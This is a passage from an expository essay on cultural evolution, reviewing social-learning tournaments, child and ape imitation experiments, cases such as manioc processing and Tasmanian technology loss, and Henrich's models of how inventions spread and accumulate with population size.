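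The winning program, *discountmachine*, copied almost every time it learned, and so did the runner-up, although the organisers had expected a mixture of copying and innovation to win. *Discountmachine* also gave less weight to older information. For example, suppose a behaviour had a payoff of 10 five rounds ago, the average payoff is 2, and each payoff has a 10 percent chance of changing in any round. The program would estimate the behaviour's current payoff at about 6.7. It used such estimates to decide whether another round of learning was worth the payoff it would give up in that round. When the organisers altered *discountmachine* so that it could learn only by innovating, it came last among the finalists.

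In the first stage, 53 percent of observations taught the observer no new behaviour, usually because it already knew the one it saw. Copying still won because individuals normally perform the best behaviour they know, so a copier sees a selection of good behaviours without having to try the failures. If the average behaviour has a payoff of 1, an innovator can expect 1 from a new behaviour. With the kind of payoffs used in the tournament, the better of two random behaviours averages 1.5, and the best of five averages about 2.3.

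Rendell's team tested the explanation with simulations in which copiers couldn't benefit from other individuals' choices, and copying did poorly. Copying had worked in the tournament because the individuals being copied had already tried several behaviours and could tell which was best, so the tournament isn't evidence that copying is good in itself. They could tell easily because each behaviour had a payoff they could read directly. People often have a harder time, because they have to judge a farming method or a medicine from a few unclear results.

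Copiers in the tournament were still free riders, as in Rogers's model. The more successful an entry was in the tournament, the worse a population did when it consisted of that entry alone. Populations that learned only by copying depended on mistakes for new behaviour, since a failed attempt to copy sometimes produced something nobody else was doing. When the organisers removed these mistakes, such populations did badly. *Discountmachine* still won against other entries when the mistakes were removed, because its competitors innovated and it could copy them. The tournament therefore shows which strategy an individual should choose when others are innovating, but not what a whole society should do.

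Behaviours in this tournament could change in value, but nobody could improve them. *The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution* (Miu, Rendell and colleagues, 2024) describes a second tournament, with 51 entries, that added a fourth move called Refine. Each use of Refine raised the payoff of a known behaviour, by a smaller amount each time. Anyone who copied a refined behaviour also received the improvements. After about ten refinements, a behaviour had a higher payoff than the best unrefined one.

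Everyone gained from living in a population with highly refined behaviour, but the individuals who did the refining usually lost by it, because they gave up rounds of payoffs and others soon copied the result. The best entries refined only when they expected to recover the lost payoffs before others caught up. These entries did better than the rest while behaviours were still crude. Once behaviours were highly refined, a much simpler strategy could displace them by copying one individual once and never learning again. Nearly anything it copied was already excellent, so more learning would have wasted time.

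Miu and colleagues suggest that this may be why people copy so trustingly. Their result depends on strong assumptions: refining always worked, nobody could combine two behaviours into a new one, and inventors couldn't charge others for using their work. A society with patents or paid researchers can avoid part of the problem. If the result carries over, a population needs individuals who are good at improving things to become advanced, but after that an ordinary member can prosper by copying.

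Programmers in public contests behave much as the tournaments suggest they would. *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* reports that when anyone could read and reuse earlier entries, half of all entries were nearly identical to the current leader's code. In only 3.8 percent of entries were at least half the lines new. But those contests published everyone's scores, so competitors knew whom to copy. People may be unusually good at copying without being unusually eager to do it. According to *Higher frequency of social learning in China than in the West*, several research groups have found that people in laboratory tests copy less than they should to earn as much as possible.

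### Children and other apes

The psychologist Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007) gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half to find out whether people are better at copying than other apes. The tests covered physical problems, such as keeping track of a hidden reward, comparing quantities or choosing a suitable tool, and social ones, such as following someone's gaze or solving a problem after watching a demonstration.

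Children and chimpanzees both got about 68 percent right on the physical tests, and orangutans got 59 percent. The children got 74 percent on the social tests, compared with 36 percent for chimpanzees and 33 percent for orangutans. If human intelligence were simply more of what chimpanzees have, the children should have been ahead on both. The spread view explains the pattern better, since it predicts that the gap will appear first in learning from others. Still, results from toddlers can't settle how adults reason. Pinker could reply that the ability to think about causes matures later, so a test at age two and a half would miss much of it.

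Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten (2005) looked at what chimpanzees and children copy. A demonstrator poked a stick into a hole in the top of a puzzle box, then used it to get a reward through an opening in the front. The first step did nothing. With an opaque box, nobody could see this, and young chimpanzees from an African sanctuary copied both steps. With a transparent box, they could see that the stick only hit a barrier, and they mostly went straight to the front. Children aged three and four copied the useless step with both boxes.

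The chimpanzees were more efficient and showed some understanding of how the box worked. But copying every step helps when the learner can't tell which steps matter. Boyd and colleagues report that children in small-scale societies also copy unnecessary steps, so Western schooling can't be the whole explanation. Children might also copy these steps to please the adult, or because they think they are learning the rules of a game. The experiment shows that children copy closely, but not that they do so because close copying preserves useful techniques.

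Researchers disagree about how closely people need to copy for skills to accumulate. Imitation means copying the actions themselves, while emulation means working out one's own way to reach the same result. *The evolution of high-fidelity social learning* (2020) summarises conflicting experiments. In some, both methods allowed skills to build up, and in others emulation wasn't enough. Even imitation failed to preserve the technique for making early kinds of stone tools, and learners may have needed a teacher who used gestures or language.

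The third comparison tested accumulation directly. Lewis Dean and colleagues (2012) built a puzzle box with three stages, each building on the one before and giving a better reward. They gave it to groups of chimpanzees, capuchin monkeys and children aged three and four. After 30 hours, only 1 of 33 chimpanzees had reached the last stage, and 4 more had reached the second. After 53 hours, no capuchin had reached the last stage and only 2 had reached the second. After two and a half hours, at least two children had reached the last stage in five of the eight groups of children.

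The children taught one another, copied one another's actions and shared their rewards, and those who received more of this help got further with the box. The apes and monkeys did almost none of this. These results fit the spread view well, although Dean and colleagues didn't control which children received help. Abler children may have attracted more help or used it better. Solving the box also took some reasoning, and at least one child in a group had to find each stage before others could copy it.

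A serious objection to all three comparisons is that they may have measured upbringing as much as inborn ability. By the age of two and a half, children have spent thousands of hours with adults who show them things, name objects, correct mistakes and praise them for joining in, so they come to the test with long practice at learning from people. In the first two experiments the demonstrator was also human, so only the children watched a member of their own species.

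Some evidence supports this objection. Michael Tomasello, Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and Ann Kruger found in 1993 that chimpanzees raised by people imitated new actions with objects about as well as young children, while chimpanzees raised by their mothers did much worse. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes goes further in *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), arguing that people learn how to imitate from the culture around them. The objection is weakest against Dean's experiment, where the animals could watch members of their own species and still made little progress. Even if upbringing explains much of the gap, this would hardly help the generation view, because it would mean that people learn the ability to copy partly from others.

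### Explorers, seals and caribou

Laboratory tasks are much simpler than surviving in an unfamiliar place. Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) describes harder cases, involving explorers and traditional techniques. In one, Robert Burke and William Wills crossed Australia from south to north in 1860 and 1861. On the way back, they and a companion, John King, became stranded at Cooper Creek, in the dry interior. The local Yandruwandha people gave them fish and cakes made from nardoo, a kind of fern. The explorers later gathered nardoo and made their own flour, but they grew weaker even while eating plenty of it. Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and traditional preparation reduces the danger. Burke and Wills died, but King went to live with the Yandruwandha and survived.

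This case shows the danger of copying only part of a technique. The explorers knew which plant to eat but not what made it safe, and they couldn't tell from the flour that it was unsafe. The men were already exhausted and short of food, so we can't be sure how much the missing vitamin contributed. People nearby could have taught them, but Burke had driven some of them away with gunfire. Like Franklin's men, the explorers failed partly because they didn't learn from their neighbours.

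The seal-hunting part of the Netsilik winter kit has drawn more criticism. In Boyd and colleagues' account, seals keep several breathing holes open in the snow-covered ice, so hunters work in teams to watch as many as possible. A hunter opens a hole, smells it to check that a seal still uses it, and feels its shape with a curved piece of antler to plan the thrust. He then covers most of the hole with snow, ties a bit of down over the remaining gap, and waits, sometimes for hours, for the down to move. The harpoon's head comes off inside the seal but stays attached to a line.

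Slate Star Codex's *Highlights From The Comments On Cultural Evolution* collects readers' objections to Henrich's version. One reader points out that a stranded explorer doesn't need to copy the Inuit method exactly, because the aim is to kill and eat seals, and a ship's crew would have metal and wood for spears. The same reader complains that Henrich makes the task sound harder by saying that the seal has to be cooked, when the Inuit ate seal meat raw. Henrich's wording was misleading, but it had some basis. Another reader replies that the Inuit ate fresh meat raw but used lamps burning seal oil or blubber to cook some of what they brought back to camp.

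An outsider with metal and wood would have to invent less than a list of Inuit tools suggests. Franklin's men had all these materials and still starved, though Boyd, in *Culture*, puts the crew at 129 men, who would have needed far more seals than a small Netsilik group. The hardest thing to replace was probably the knowledge of where the seals' holes were and how seals behaved. An outsider could discover this in time, but might run out of food first.

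In one of Henrich's examples, the Naskapi, caribou hunters in Labrador, decided where to hunt by heating a caribou's shoulder blade over hot coals and reading the cracks and burnt spots as a map. Henrich adopts Omar Khayyam Moore's 1957 suggestion that the ritual helped by making the hunters unpredictable. Suppose there are two hunting grounds and the hunters choose the eastern one 70 percent of the time. Caribou that learn to stay in the west will meet them only 30 percent of the time. If the hunters choose between the two at random, they will find the caribou half the time whatever the animals do. People are bad at choosing randomly, so the hunters might have done it better by reading a cracked bone, even though they thought they were getting advice.

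This explanation is ingenious, but each step needs evidence. The caribou would have to learn where hunters went and change their movements in response. The cracks would have to be close to random, though they may follow the thinner parts of the bone. And the hunters would have to follow the cracks instead of reading into them what they already believed. Moore proposed a hypothesis but did not compare hunts with and without the ritual. In its favour, one Slate Star Codex reader adds that a laborious ritual is more likely to give a random result because people are less tempted to repeat it until they get the answer they want. Even so, the example gives little reason to think that this ritual was useful, though it shows how one could be without anyone knowing why.

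### Manioc and slow poisons

Manioc, also called cassava, is a better test of whether people can benefit from a technique they don't understand. Bitter varieties of this starchy root release cyanide. The Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the roots, separate the liquid from the solids, boil the liquid, and leave the solids for a couple of days before baking them. Henrich argues that no individual would have a good reason to do all this. Boiling is enough to remove the bitter taste and prevent immediate illness. A cook who stopped there would save hours of work every day and notice nothing wrong, while small doses of cyanide damaged the family's health over many years. Portuguese traders took manioc to Africa without the Amazonian technique, and chronic cyanide poisoning remains a problem in parts of the continent.

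Critics answer that people can work out much about manioc for themselves. Badly prepared bitter manioc can cause dizziness and vomiting within hours, and a cook can test a new method on animals or compare the taste. A Slate Star Codex reader relays a colleague's account that everyone in central East Africa knows manioc can make you sick, and that people there plant it away from children and goats and eat it mainly when better crops fail. Amazonians could therefore have developed their method through centuries of deliberate experiments and passed on their reasons as well as the steps.

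These objections are right about fast poisoning but do less to explain how people could detect slow poisoning. Soaking the root for four hours has almost no effect on the cyanide, a day can halve it, and several days can cut it to less than a sixth. After some amount of soaking, the root no longer causes vomiting but is still dangerous in a way no cook can see or taste. African farmers also soak, ferment and dry the roots, and outbreaks of konzo, a paralysis of the legs linked to cassava, have tended to come when drought or war led people to cut the process short. This weakens the claim that Africans never found a safe technique, but it strengthens the claim that dropping a step because it seems unnecessary can do great harm.

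Copying and then checking works badly in such a case, because the check finds nothing wrong. A person does better to copy the whole procedure, including the steps that seem pointless, as the children did with the transparent box. But this helps only if the procedure is sound, since people who copy every step will preserve a useless or harmful procedure just as well. We also can't infer what the inventors knew from a cook's ignorance today. The people who first grated and soaked manioc may have had good reasons for each step whose effect they could notice, and may have learned only by luck, or never, that the extra days also protected them from the slow poison.

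## How one invention spreads through a group

A technique that works can still take a long time to spread. Henrich, in *Why societies vary in their rates of innovation* (2009), gives the example of scurvy, which killed more European sailors between 1500 and 1800 than all other causes combined. In 1601 Captain James Lancaster commanded a small fleet in which only the lead ship carried lemon juice. Its crew stayed healthy, while 110 of the 278 men on the other ships died of scurvy. News of this reached England, but the Navy did not adopt the remedy until 1795. Since a cure already existed, sailors mainly needed it to spread, though a convincing explanation of why it worked might have persuaded the Navy sooner.

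Henrich's model separates finding an invention from copying it, which makes it possible to compare how much each contributes.

### Henrich's model

Suppose everyone in a large group could use an invention. Each person works it out alone with probability ε. Anyone who fails can observe *k* other people, and has a probability λ of picking up the invention from each one who has it. λ depends on how hard the technique is to copy, how good the learner is at copying, and how willing the user is to share it. We want to know *p*, the share of people who end up with the invention.

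It is easiest to start with the people who miss out. A randomly chosen contact has the invention with probability *p*, so a learner picks it up from that contact with probability λ*p*. The chance of failing with all *k* contacts is (1 − λ*p*)ᵏ. Someone who misses out must also have failed to invent it, so

1 − *p* = (1 − ε)(1 − λ*p*)ᵏ.

Henrich writes this as

*p* = ε + (1 − ε)(1 − (1 − λ*p*)ᵏ),

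where ε is the share who invent it and the rest of the right-hand side is the share who don't but manage to copy it. Because *p* appears on both sides, we usually have to solve the equation by repeated guessing. We put a guess for *p* into the right-hand side, use the result as the next guess, and continue until the number stops changing.

### Geniuses and Butterflies

In *The Secret of Our Success*, Henrich illustrates the model with two imaginary populations, Geniuses and Butterflies (retold in Farnam Street's *Being Smart is Not Enough*). A Genius would come up with a certain invention once in 10 lifetimes, and a Butterfly once in 1,000. But a Genius has one friend to learn from, while a Butterfly has ten. Members of both populations succeed half the time when they try to learn the invention from a friend who has it.

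For the Geniuses, ε = 0.1, *k* = 1 and λ = 0.5. The equation becomes *p* = 0.1 + 0.45*p*, so *p* is 0.1/0.55, or about 18 percent. More than half of the Geniuses who have the invention came up with it themselves. For the Butterflies, ε = 0.001, *k* = 10 and λ = 0.5, so *p* is about 99.9 percent, and almost all of those who have the invention copied it.

This comparison changes two things at once, since the Butterflies are both less inventive and better connected. In the next table, members of both populations have the same number of friends.

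| Friends (*k*) | λ*k* | Geniuses with the invention | Butterflies with the invention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 18% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 1.0 | 48% | 6% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 81% | 76% |
| 10 | 5.0 | 99.9% | 99.9% |

The Geniuses are 100 times as inventive as the Butterflies. When everyone has one friend, the invention is about 90 times as common among the Geniuses. When everyone has three, the share of Geniuses who have the invention is only five percentage points higher. The Butterflies gain far more from a third friend, which raises their share from 6 percent to 76 percent.

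### Why spread suddenly takes off

The jump happens around the point where λ*k* passes 1. If each person observes *k* others, each user of the invention has *k* observers on average, and λ*k* of them pick it up. For the Geniuses, λ*k* is ½, so each inventor passes the invention on to an average of half a person directly, a quarter of a person at the next step, and so on. The total, including the inventor, is 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, or two people. When λ*k* is below 1, each inventor accounts for about 1/(1 − λ*k*) users, so the final share is roughly ε/(1 − λ*k*). For the Geniuses this gives 20 percent. The true share is slightly lower, at 18 percent, because some observers already have the invention.

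If λ*k* is above 1, each user passes the invention on to more than one other person, and it spreads until most observers already have it. Epidemiologists use the same reasoning to predict whether a disease will spread, based on how many people each patient infects.

*One cultural parent makes no culture* (Enquist, Strimling and colleagues, 2010) considers a skill that nobody reinvents, so each generation has to learn it from the one before. It proves that the skill can last in a large population only if λ*k* is greater than 1, where *k* is the number of adults each learner observes and λ is the chance of learning the skill from any one of them who has it. One teacher per learner is therefore never enough unless copying is perfect. If each learner observes one random adult and copies the skill 90 percent of the time when that adult has it, the share of people with the skill falls by almost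 two thirds in ten generations.

People can make up these losses by discovering the skill on their own. But to keep it in 90 percent of the population under these conditions, 47 percent of those who fail to copy it would have to discover it themselves, and a skill that easy to discover hardly needs copying. With ten teachers, a skill can persist in 90 percent of the population without any reinvention, even if each attempt to learn from someone who has it succeeds only 23 percent of the time. The teachers have to be different people, because repeated lessons from one person who lacks the skill don't help.

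Enquist and colleagues think 90 percent accuracy in copying is rare even among humans. Birdsong is one of the most accurately copied behaviours in animals, and it still has an error rate of 15 to 25 percent per generation. Skills that seem to pass from parent to child may have other teachers too. Among the Maya, for example, sons learned to hunt from their fathers in 64 percent of cases, and from other relatives or unrelated people in the rest.

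Near the threshold, small differences between groups can mislead observers. With ε at 0.001 and λ at 0.2, raising *k* from 5 to 7 increases the share of users from about 5 percent to 58 percent. Henrich points out that an observer might think the second group was smarter, when it was only more social. Increasing λ can have an equally large effect. If people have six contacts and ε is 0.1, tripling λ from 0.1 to 0.3 raises the share from about 20 percent to 84 percent. Tripling ε instead raises it to only 48 percent.

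One of Henrich's figures is wrong. The chapter gives a share of 12 percent for ε = 0.1, *k* = 2 and λ = 0.2, but putting 0.12 into the right-hand side of the equation gives 0.143. The correct share is about 15.5 percent. This doesn't affect the argument, since the share is still small.

In *Stabilization of cultural innovations depends on population density*, Walker, Eriksson and colleagues (2021) looked for such a threshold in the history of rock art. In their version, whole communities pick up the practice from one another and sometimes lose it, for example when the few people with the skill die. The practice should last only where communities are close enough together to make up for these losses. If only the number of potential inventors mattered, rock art should instead become more common in proportion to population density.

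One study compared 119 dated sites with estimates of how many people lived in each part of the world at the time. The threshold model fitted better, with a critical density of about 12 people per 100 square kilometres. Only 6 of the sites, or about 5 percent, were in places below that density, compared with more than 40 percent of all the inhabited places and periods in the study.

This supports the model only weakly. Walker and colleagues estimated the threshold from the same sites, so it isn't surprising that few of them fall below it. The simpler model did about as well outside Australia and south-western Europe. The population estimates also depend on ancient climate, so a minimum density implies a minimum of rainfall and plant growth, which could have encouraged rock art in other ways. Walker and colleagues say only that a high enough density may be necessary for rock art to last. They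 don't think it is sufficient, because some densely populated regions have little or no known rock art.

### The wait for the first inventor

Henrich's equation applies to a population so large that some people always invent the thing, however small ε is. If ε were one in a hundred million, the equation would still give about 99.9 percent as the share of people with the Butterflies' friendships who end up with the invention. But in a group of 1,000, usually nobody would invent it, so there would be nobody to copy.

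A group of *N* people has an average of *N*ε inventors per generation. When *N*ε is small, the first inventor takes about 1/(*N*ε) generations to appear, on average. Suppose the Geniuses and the Butterflies live in groups of 1,000 and face a much harder problem, which a Genius solves with a probability of one in a million and a Butterfly with a probability of one in a hundred million. At 25 years per generation, the Geniuses will wait about 1,000 generations (25,000 years) for a solution. The Butterflies will wait about 100,000 generations (2.5 million years), which is about eight times as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed.

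When a Genius solves the problem, an average of two people ever have the solution before it disappears, and the group has to wait for someone to solve it again. When a Butterfly solves it, the share of users typically grows from 0.1 percent to 0.5, 2.5, 12, 45, 92 and 99.8 percent over six generations. Neither population does well, because the Geniuses soon lose the solution and the Butterflies rarely find it.

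Henrich concludes that investing in connections between people makes groups more innovative than investing in individual inventiveness does, provided each person's chance of finding the invention is "not too small relative to the total population of potential inventors". The Butterflies in this example fall far short of that condition, because it would take a population of 100 million for one of them to find the solution in an average generation.

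If copying is poor, spread limits progress on hard inventions. Making everyone ten times as inventive would produce ten times as many users, but there would still be very few, and each solution would still die out. If copying is nearly perfect, progress depends on how often someone invents something new. More friends could shorten the six generations that spreading takes by at most a few, whereas ten times the inventiveness would shorten the Butterflies' wait for an invention by 90,000 generations. AI models are close to this second case, since developers can copy their weights exactly.

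Proponents of the spread view can fairly reply that raising *N* shortens the wait just as much as raising ε does. Ten groups that share their discoveries wait a tenth as long as one group alone, even if no one becomes cleverer. But when an invention needs many simultaneous changes, as in Wentworth's examples, ε can be so small that even ten billion people are too few to make up for it.

Wild birds show a similar effect of group size. Ashton, Thornton and Ridley (2019), in *Larger group sizes facilitate the emergence and spread of innovations*, gave 16 groups of 2 to 11 Australian magpies a box with cheese behind a sliding door. In larger groups, the first bird opened the door sooner and the others learned faster. The birds probably copied each other. Of the 29 that had watched another bird succeed, 24 made their first push in the same direction as the bird they had first watched.

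The number of birds that had solved the puzzle independently did not significantly affect how fast the solution spread, as the model would predict when copying is easy. But this result comes from only 11 groups. Ashton and colleagues note that the wait could be shorter in larger groups simply because they are more likely to include a quick solver. Magpies from larger groups could also be cleverer, as an earlier study had found.

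An invention can also die out by chance after someone has found it. If λ*k* is 1.2, there is a 30 percent chance that nobody copies the first inventor, and about two thirds of inventions die out while still rare. A group that would wait 1,000 generations for an inventor would therefore wait about 3,200 for an invention that lasts. Enquist and colleagues found that a small improvement in copying near the threshold can turn a short-lived skill into a "virtually immortal" one. For the Butterflies, whose λ*k* is 5, fewer than one invention in a hundred dies out this early.

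### Different people and harder lessons

The model assumes that everyone in a group is identical, so a group must be all Geniuses or all Butterflies, but a real group can have both. If 100 of the 1,000 Butterflies were replaced by Geniuses, the wait for the hard invention would fall from 100,000 generations to about 9,200. Each user would still pass it on to four or five people on average, so the group would be very likely to keep it. A few unusually inventive people can make a big difference if others pay attention to them.

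Another assumption is that one successful lesson is enough to learn an invention. *Not by transmission alone* (Perry, Carter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes simple contagion, in which something can spread after a single exposure, from complex contagion, in which people need several. A joke may spread by simple contagion and a difficult method of preparing food by complex contagion.

Henrich's original result can reverse when people need several examples before they adopt an invention. Suppose they adopt it only if at least two friends successfully pass it on. At the start, only one Butterfly in 1,000 has the invention, so hardly any have two friends who do, and the share stays at about 0.1 percent. Geniuses with ten friends each would start at 10 percent and eventually reach about 99 percent, because their inventiveness supplies enough early users for the invention to spread.

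How far an invention spreads also depends on who knows whom. The model treats contacts as a random sample of the population, but people's friends are often friends with one another. Perry and colleagues explain that tight clusters can trap information that would spread easily through a looser network. But clusters can help complex contagion, because several friends may adopt something and reinforce one another. In one study, a new health behaviour spread more widely through clustered networks than through random ones.

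The model follows a single invention, so it can't show how many inventions build on one another. It also leaves out what people give up when they learn and share. Keeping up ten friendships takes time that a Butterfly could have spent on something else, and people who share a useful technique may lose an advantage over their rivals. Henrich describes this as a cooperation problem, because a group does best if everyone shares, but each member does best by learning from the others and keeping their own techniques secret. Masters of a craft often dealt with this by taking only a few apprentices, demanding years of work from them, and making them promise not to set up shop in the same town.

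Henrich saw a more extreme case among Mapuche farmers in southern Chile. They hid their successes because they believed that other people's envy could cause illness or bad luck, and anyone who asked too many questions risked a bad reputation. As a result, farmers knew little about their neighbours' methods or yields. Such a community may have many good farmers living close together and still have a low λ, and new neighbours would barely raise it unless people also became willing to talk.

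## How improvements accumulate across populations

A kayak or a steam engine contains many inventions, and each had to survive until somebody added the next. In *Innovation in the collective brain*, Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016) explain how this can happen by treating a society as a "collective brain", a network of people who learn from one another much as neurons exchange signals. They contrast this with Pinker's account, in which a complex new idea arises when someone "knuckles down, racks his brain" and comes up with something.

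### Luck, recombination and small improvements

Muthukrishna and Henrich think that inventions come mainly from luck, recombining existing ideas and small improvements. The microwave oven began by luck when Percy Spencer noticed that radar microwaves had melted a chocolate bar in his pocket. Charles Goodyear accidentally brought rubber into contact with a hot stove and found that it became tougher instead of melting. He had learned at a rubber company what was wrong with ordinary rubber, so he could see why the result mattered. Muthukrishna and Henrich credit his culture for this preparation. Pinker could equally credit Goodyear's own insight for the recognition, so the story doesn't favour either view.

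Contact between groups creates more opportunities for recombination. Ten ideas can form 45 pairs, so two isolated groups with ten different ideas each can try 90 pairs between them. If the groups meet, they can try 190, including 100 that neither could have tried alone. *Greater than the sum of its parts?* modelled migrants bringing together the ideas of separate populations, and found that small changes in population size had disproportionate effects on the number of cultural traits. Most pairs of ideas are useless, though, so people still need knowledge to guide their guesses, as in Yaman and colleagues' experiment.

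Muthukrishna and Henrich see simultaneous discovery as a sign that innovations come from recombining existing ideas. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at natural selection after reading Thomas Malthus's essays and Robert Chambers's *Vestiges of the Natural History of Creation*, and both had travelled widely among islands. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, and historians have collected hundreds of similar cases. If each discovery needed one exceptional mind, such coincidences should be rare. They suggest that someone else could have made Darwin's discovery, but not that anyone could have, since many people read Malthus without discovering natural selection.

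Small improvements account for much of what people credit to famous inventors. At least 22 people had made incandescent light bulbs before Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan, and Gutenberg mainly popularised printing techniques that already existed. Muthukrishna and Henrich acknowledge that they rely on selected examples because they know of no systematic study of a random sample of inventions. The examples show that all three sources of innovation exist, but not how much each contributes or how often someone makes a larger leap by reasoning.

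### Why larger groups can keep harder skills

Small improvements accumulate only if people don't lose them faster than they make them. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, models this with a skill such as basket-making. Everyone in the new generation tries to copy the best basket-maker of the previous one. Most learners end up worse than this teacher, but a few end up better through luck, mistakes or experiments. The best of them then becomes the teacher of the next generation. The average skill changes in each generation by

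−α + β(γ + ln *N*).

Here α is how far the most common result falls short of the teacher's skill, so it is larger for skills that are harder to copy. β measures how widely the learners' results vary, *N* is the number of people who learn from the same pool of teachers, ln is the natural logarithm, and γ is a constant of about 0.577. The second term, β(γ + ln *N*), is the expected gap between the best of *N* learners and the most common result. If this gap is larger than α, the best learner surpasses the teacher on average, and the next generation has a better example to copy.

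Suppose α is 7 and β is 1. The most common result is then 7 points below the teacher. With 1,000 learners, the best learner should score about 7.5 points above the most common result, which is half a point above the teacher. With 100 learners, the best would score only about 5.2 points above it, so the group would lose 1.8 points in a generation.

Setting the change to zero gives the critical population, *N*\* = e^(α/β − γ). Below this size, the skill declines.

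| α/β | Learners who surpass the teacher | Critical population | Change with 4,000 learners | Change with 1,000 learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 in 1,100 | 616 | +1.87β | +0.49β |
| 8 | 1 in 3,000 | 1,670 | +0.87β | −0.51β |
| 9 | 1 in 8,100 | 4,550 | −0.13β | −1.51β |

When the number of learners falls from 4,000 to 1,000, people therefore keep improving the easiest skill, though more slowly, but start to lose the middle one. Henrich expects the losses to stop once the remaining techniques are simple enough for a group of that size to copy.

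Population size has a weak effect here, as it did in Wentworth's argument about blind search, because the effect is logarithmic. Doubling the number of learners adds only 0.69β. But in Henrich's model the group gains this amount every generation, because everyone starts from the latest improvement, and small gains can add up to a lot over centuries.

Changes in the learners have a much larger effect. If people halve their copying losses, or if their results vary twice as much, α/β falls from 9 to 4.5 and the critical population falls from 4,550 to about 50. Either change does as much to preserve the skill as having 90 times as many people. This is a problem for anyone who uses the model to argue that population size matters more than ability.

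The model doesn't specify whether improvements come from lucky mistakes or deliberate experiments, because β covers both. Henrich thinks people soon make most of the improvements they can work out by ordinary reasoning, which leaves only the difficult and counterintuitive ones. Improvement requires variation, because if everyone copied perfectly, α and β would both be zero and the skill would never change.

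Muthukrishna and Henrich turn *N*, α and β into three general influences on how fast a society innovates: sociality (how many people learn from one another), transmission fidelity and variance. They note that larger cities produce more new patents per person. Writing, printing and better teaching improve fidelity. For variance, they cite a comparison of 68 countries that found more innovation where people's values and beliefs differed more. These correlations may have other explanations. Inventive people move to cities, for example, and wealth may make a country both more innovative and more tolerant of differences.

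### The Tasmanian case

Henrich developed the model to explain why Tasmanians had such simple technology. People walked to Tasmania from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, Tasmanians used only about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians across the 200-kilometre strait had almost all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers and many kinds of net. One archaeologist estimated that there were about 4,000 Tasmanians. Henrich excludes children and assumes that men and women practised different crafts, which leaves about 1,000 people to learn each skill.

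Excavations show that Tasmanians gradually gave up at least one kind of tool. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, but only one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared altogether about 3,500 years ago. Over the same period, stone tools became somewhat finer. The model predicts this mixture of loss and improvement if bone tools were harder to learn than stone tools.

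Henrich's model also explains why bone tools never came back. In the model, people can reinvent a hard skill many times, but a population that is too small loses it each time. If people had lost bone tools by chance, somebody should have reinvented them in the following millennia, and the practice should have spread again.

Some archaeologists suggest that Tasmanians gave up certain tools because they no longer needed them in their cold, maritime climate. In response, Henrich points to Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, where the climate is similar or harsher. Its people made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps with seven tools, and they had bows, seal nets and sewn clothing. They outnumbered the Tasmanians by at least two to one and had contact with larger groups to the north.

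The evidence on fishing is more doubtful. Fish bones disappear from Tasmanian sites about 3,800 years ago, and the islanders Europeans met refused to eat fish. However, the archaeologist Everett Bassett suggests that the earlier fish bones came from the stomachs of butchered seals. Henrich replies that seal bones continue after the fish bones stop, and that the argument would hold even if Tasmanians had never fished.

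In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) reject the whole account. They say that bone points are the only artefact we know Tasmanians stopped making, and that making one took little more than breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Tasmanians continued to make harder things, such as woven baskets, waterproof shelters and bark canoes. If the model were right, they should have lost those skills first. Vaesen and colleagues call the canoes seaworthy, while Henrich describes crude rafts that women had to swim beside and pull.

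This objection seriously weakens the idea of a general decline. Tasmanians may never have had many of the items on Henrich's list, so their absence isn't evidence of loss, although a small population might also explain why nobody developed them. Henrich partly answers the objection in the case of bone points. Wear marks suggest that people used some bone tools to make warm clothing, and sewing a fitted cloak takes more skill than sharpening a bone. But with 1,000 learners, people would lose a skill only if its α/β was above about 7.5. Nobody has measured α or β for any of these crafts, so we don't know whether sewing cloaks was above that level and weaving baskets below it.

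### Group size in the laboratory

Maxime Derex and colleagues (2013) tested the effect of group size by having people play a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. At the start, everyone saw how to make a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net, which could earn more but was easier to get wrong. In each round, players could see how well the other members of their group had done and choose whom to learn from. Larger groups were more likely to improve their tools and to keep making both kinds. Small groups more often lost the ability to make a working net and relied on the arrowhead instead, much as Henrich had suggested for Tasmania.

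Muthukrishna et al. (2014) varied how many teachers each student had. Ten generations of five students had to recreate a picture with unfamiliar image-editing software and then write instructions for the next generation. In one condition each student learned from one member of the previous generation, and in the other from all five. Skill rose over the generations only when students had five teachers. By the end, the worst student with five teachers did better than the best student with one. Students with five teachers learned most from the most successful teacher, but they also took ideas from the others.

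A second experiment tested for the loss of skills. The first generation learned to tie complicated climbing knots expertly, and each student in later generations learned from either one or five predecessors. Skill declined in both conditions, but it fell faster and further when each student had only one teacher. This paper and the one on arrowheads and nets appeared online on the same day, which Muthukrishna and Henrich offer as another case of simultaneous invention.

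These experiments show that the mechanism in Henrich's model can work among real people. They are weaker evidence about how important it was in history, because participants knew how well others had done, the tasks took minutes instead of years to learn, and nobody had a reason to hide a good technique. One earlier experiment found no effect of group size, perhaps because the task was too easy. That explanation fits the model, which predicts that group size matters little for skills that almost anyone can copy.

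Limiting contact within a population can help improvements accumulate. Derex and Boyd (2016) had groups of equal size combine ingredients to make remedies, and the best remedies combined results from different lines of development. In some groups, everyone could see everyone else's solutions, while others were split into subgroups with limited contact between them. Members of the fully connected groups soon copied the same successful solution and stopped exploring alternatives. The partly connected groups kept more variety and produced complex remedies that no fully connected group found.

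Muthukrishna and Henrich accept that there is an ideal amount of contact, but they think human societies are still below it, because real social networks are much sparser than laboratory ones. Even if that is true of whole societies, it may not be true of a small research field in which everyone reads the same papers. The experiment also shows that the same people can be more or less inventive depending on whom they can copy.

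### Do larger populations have better tools?

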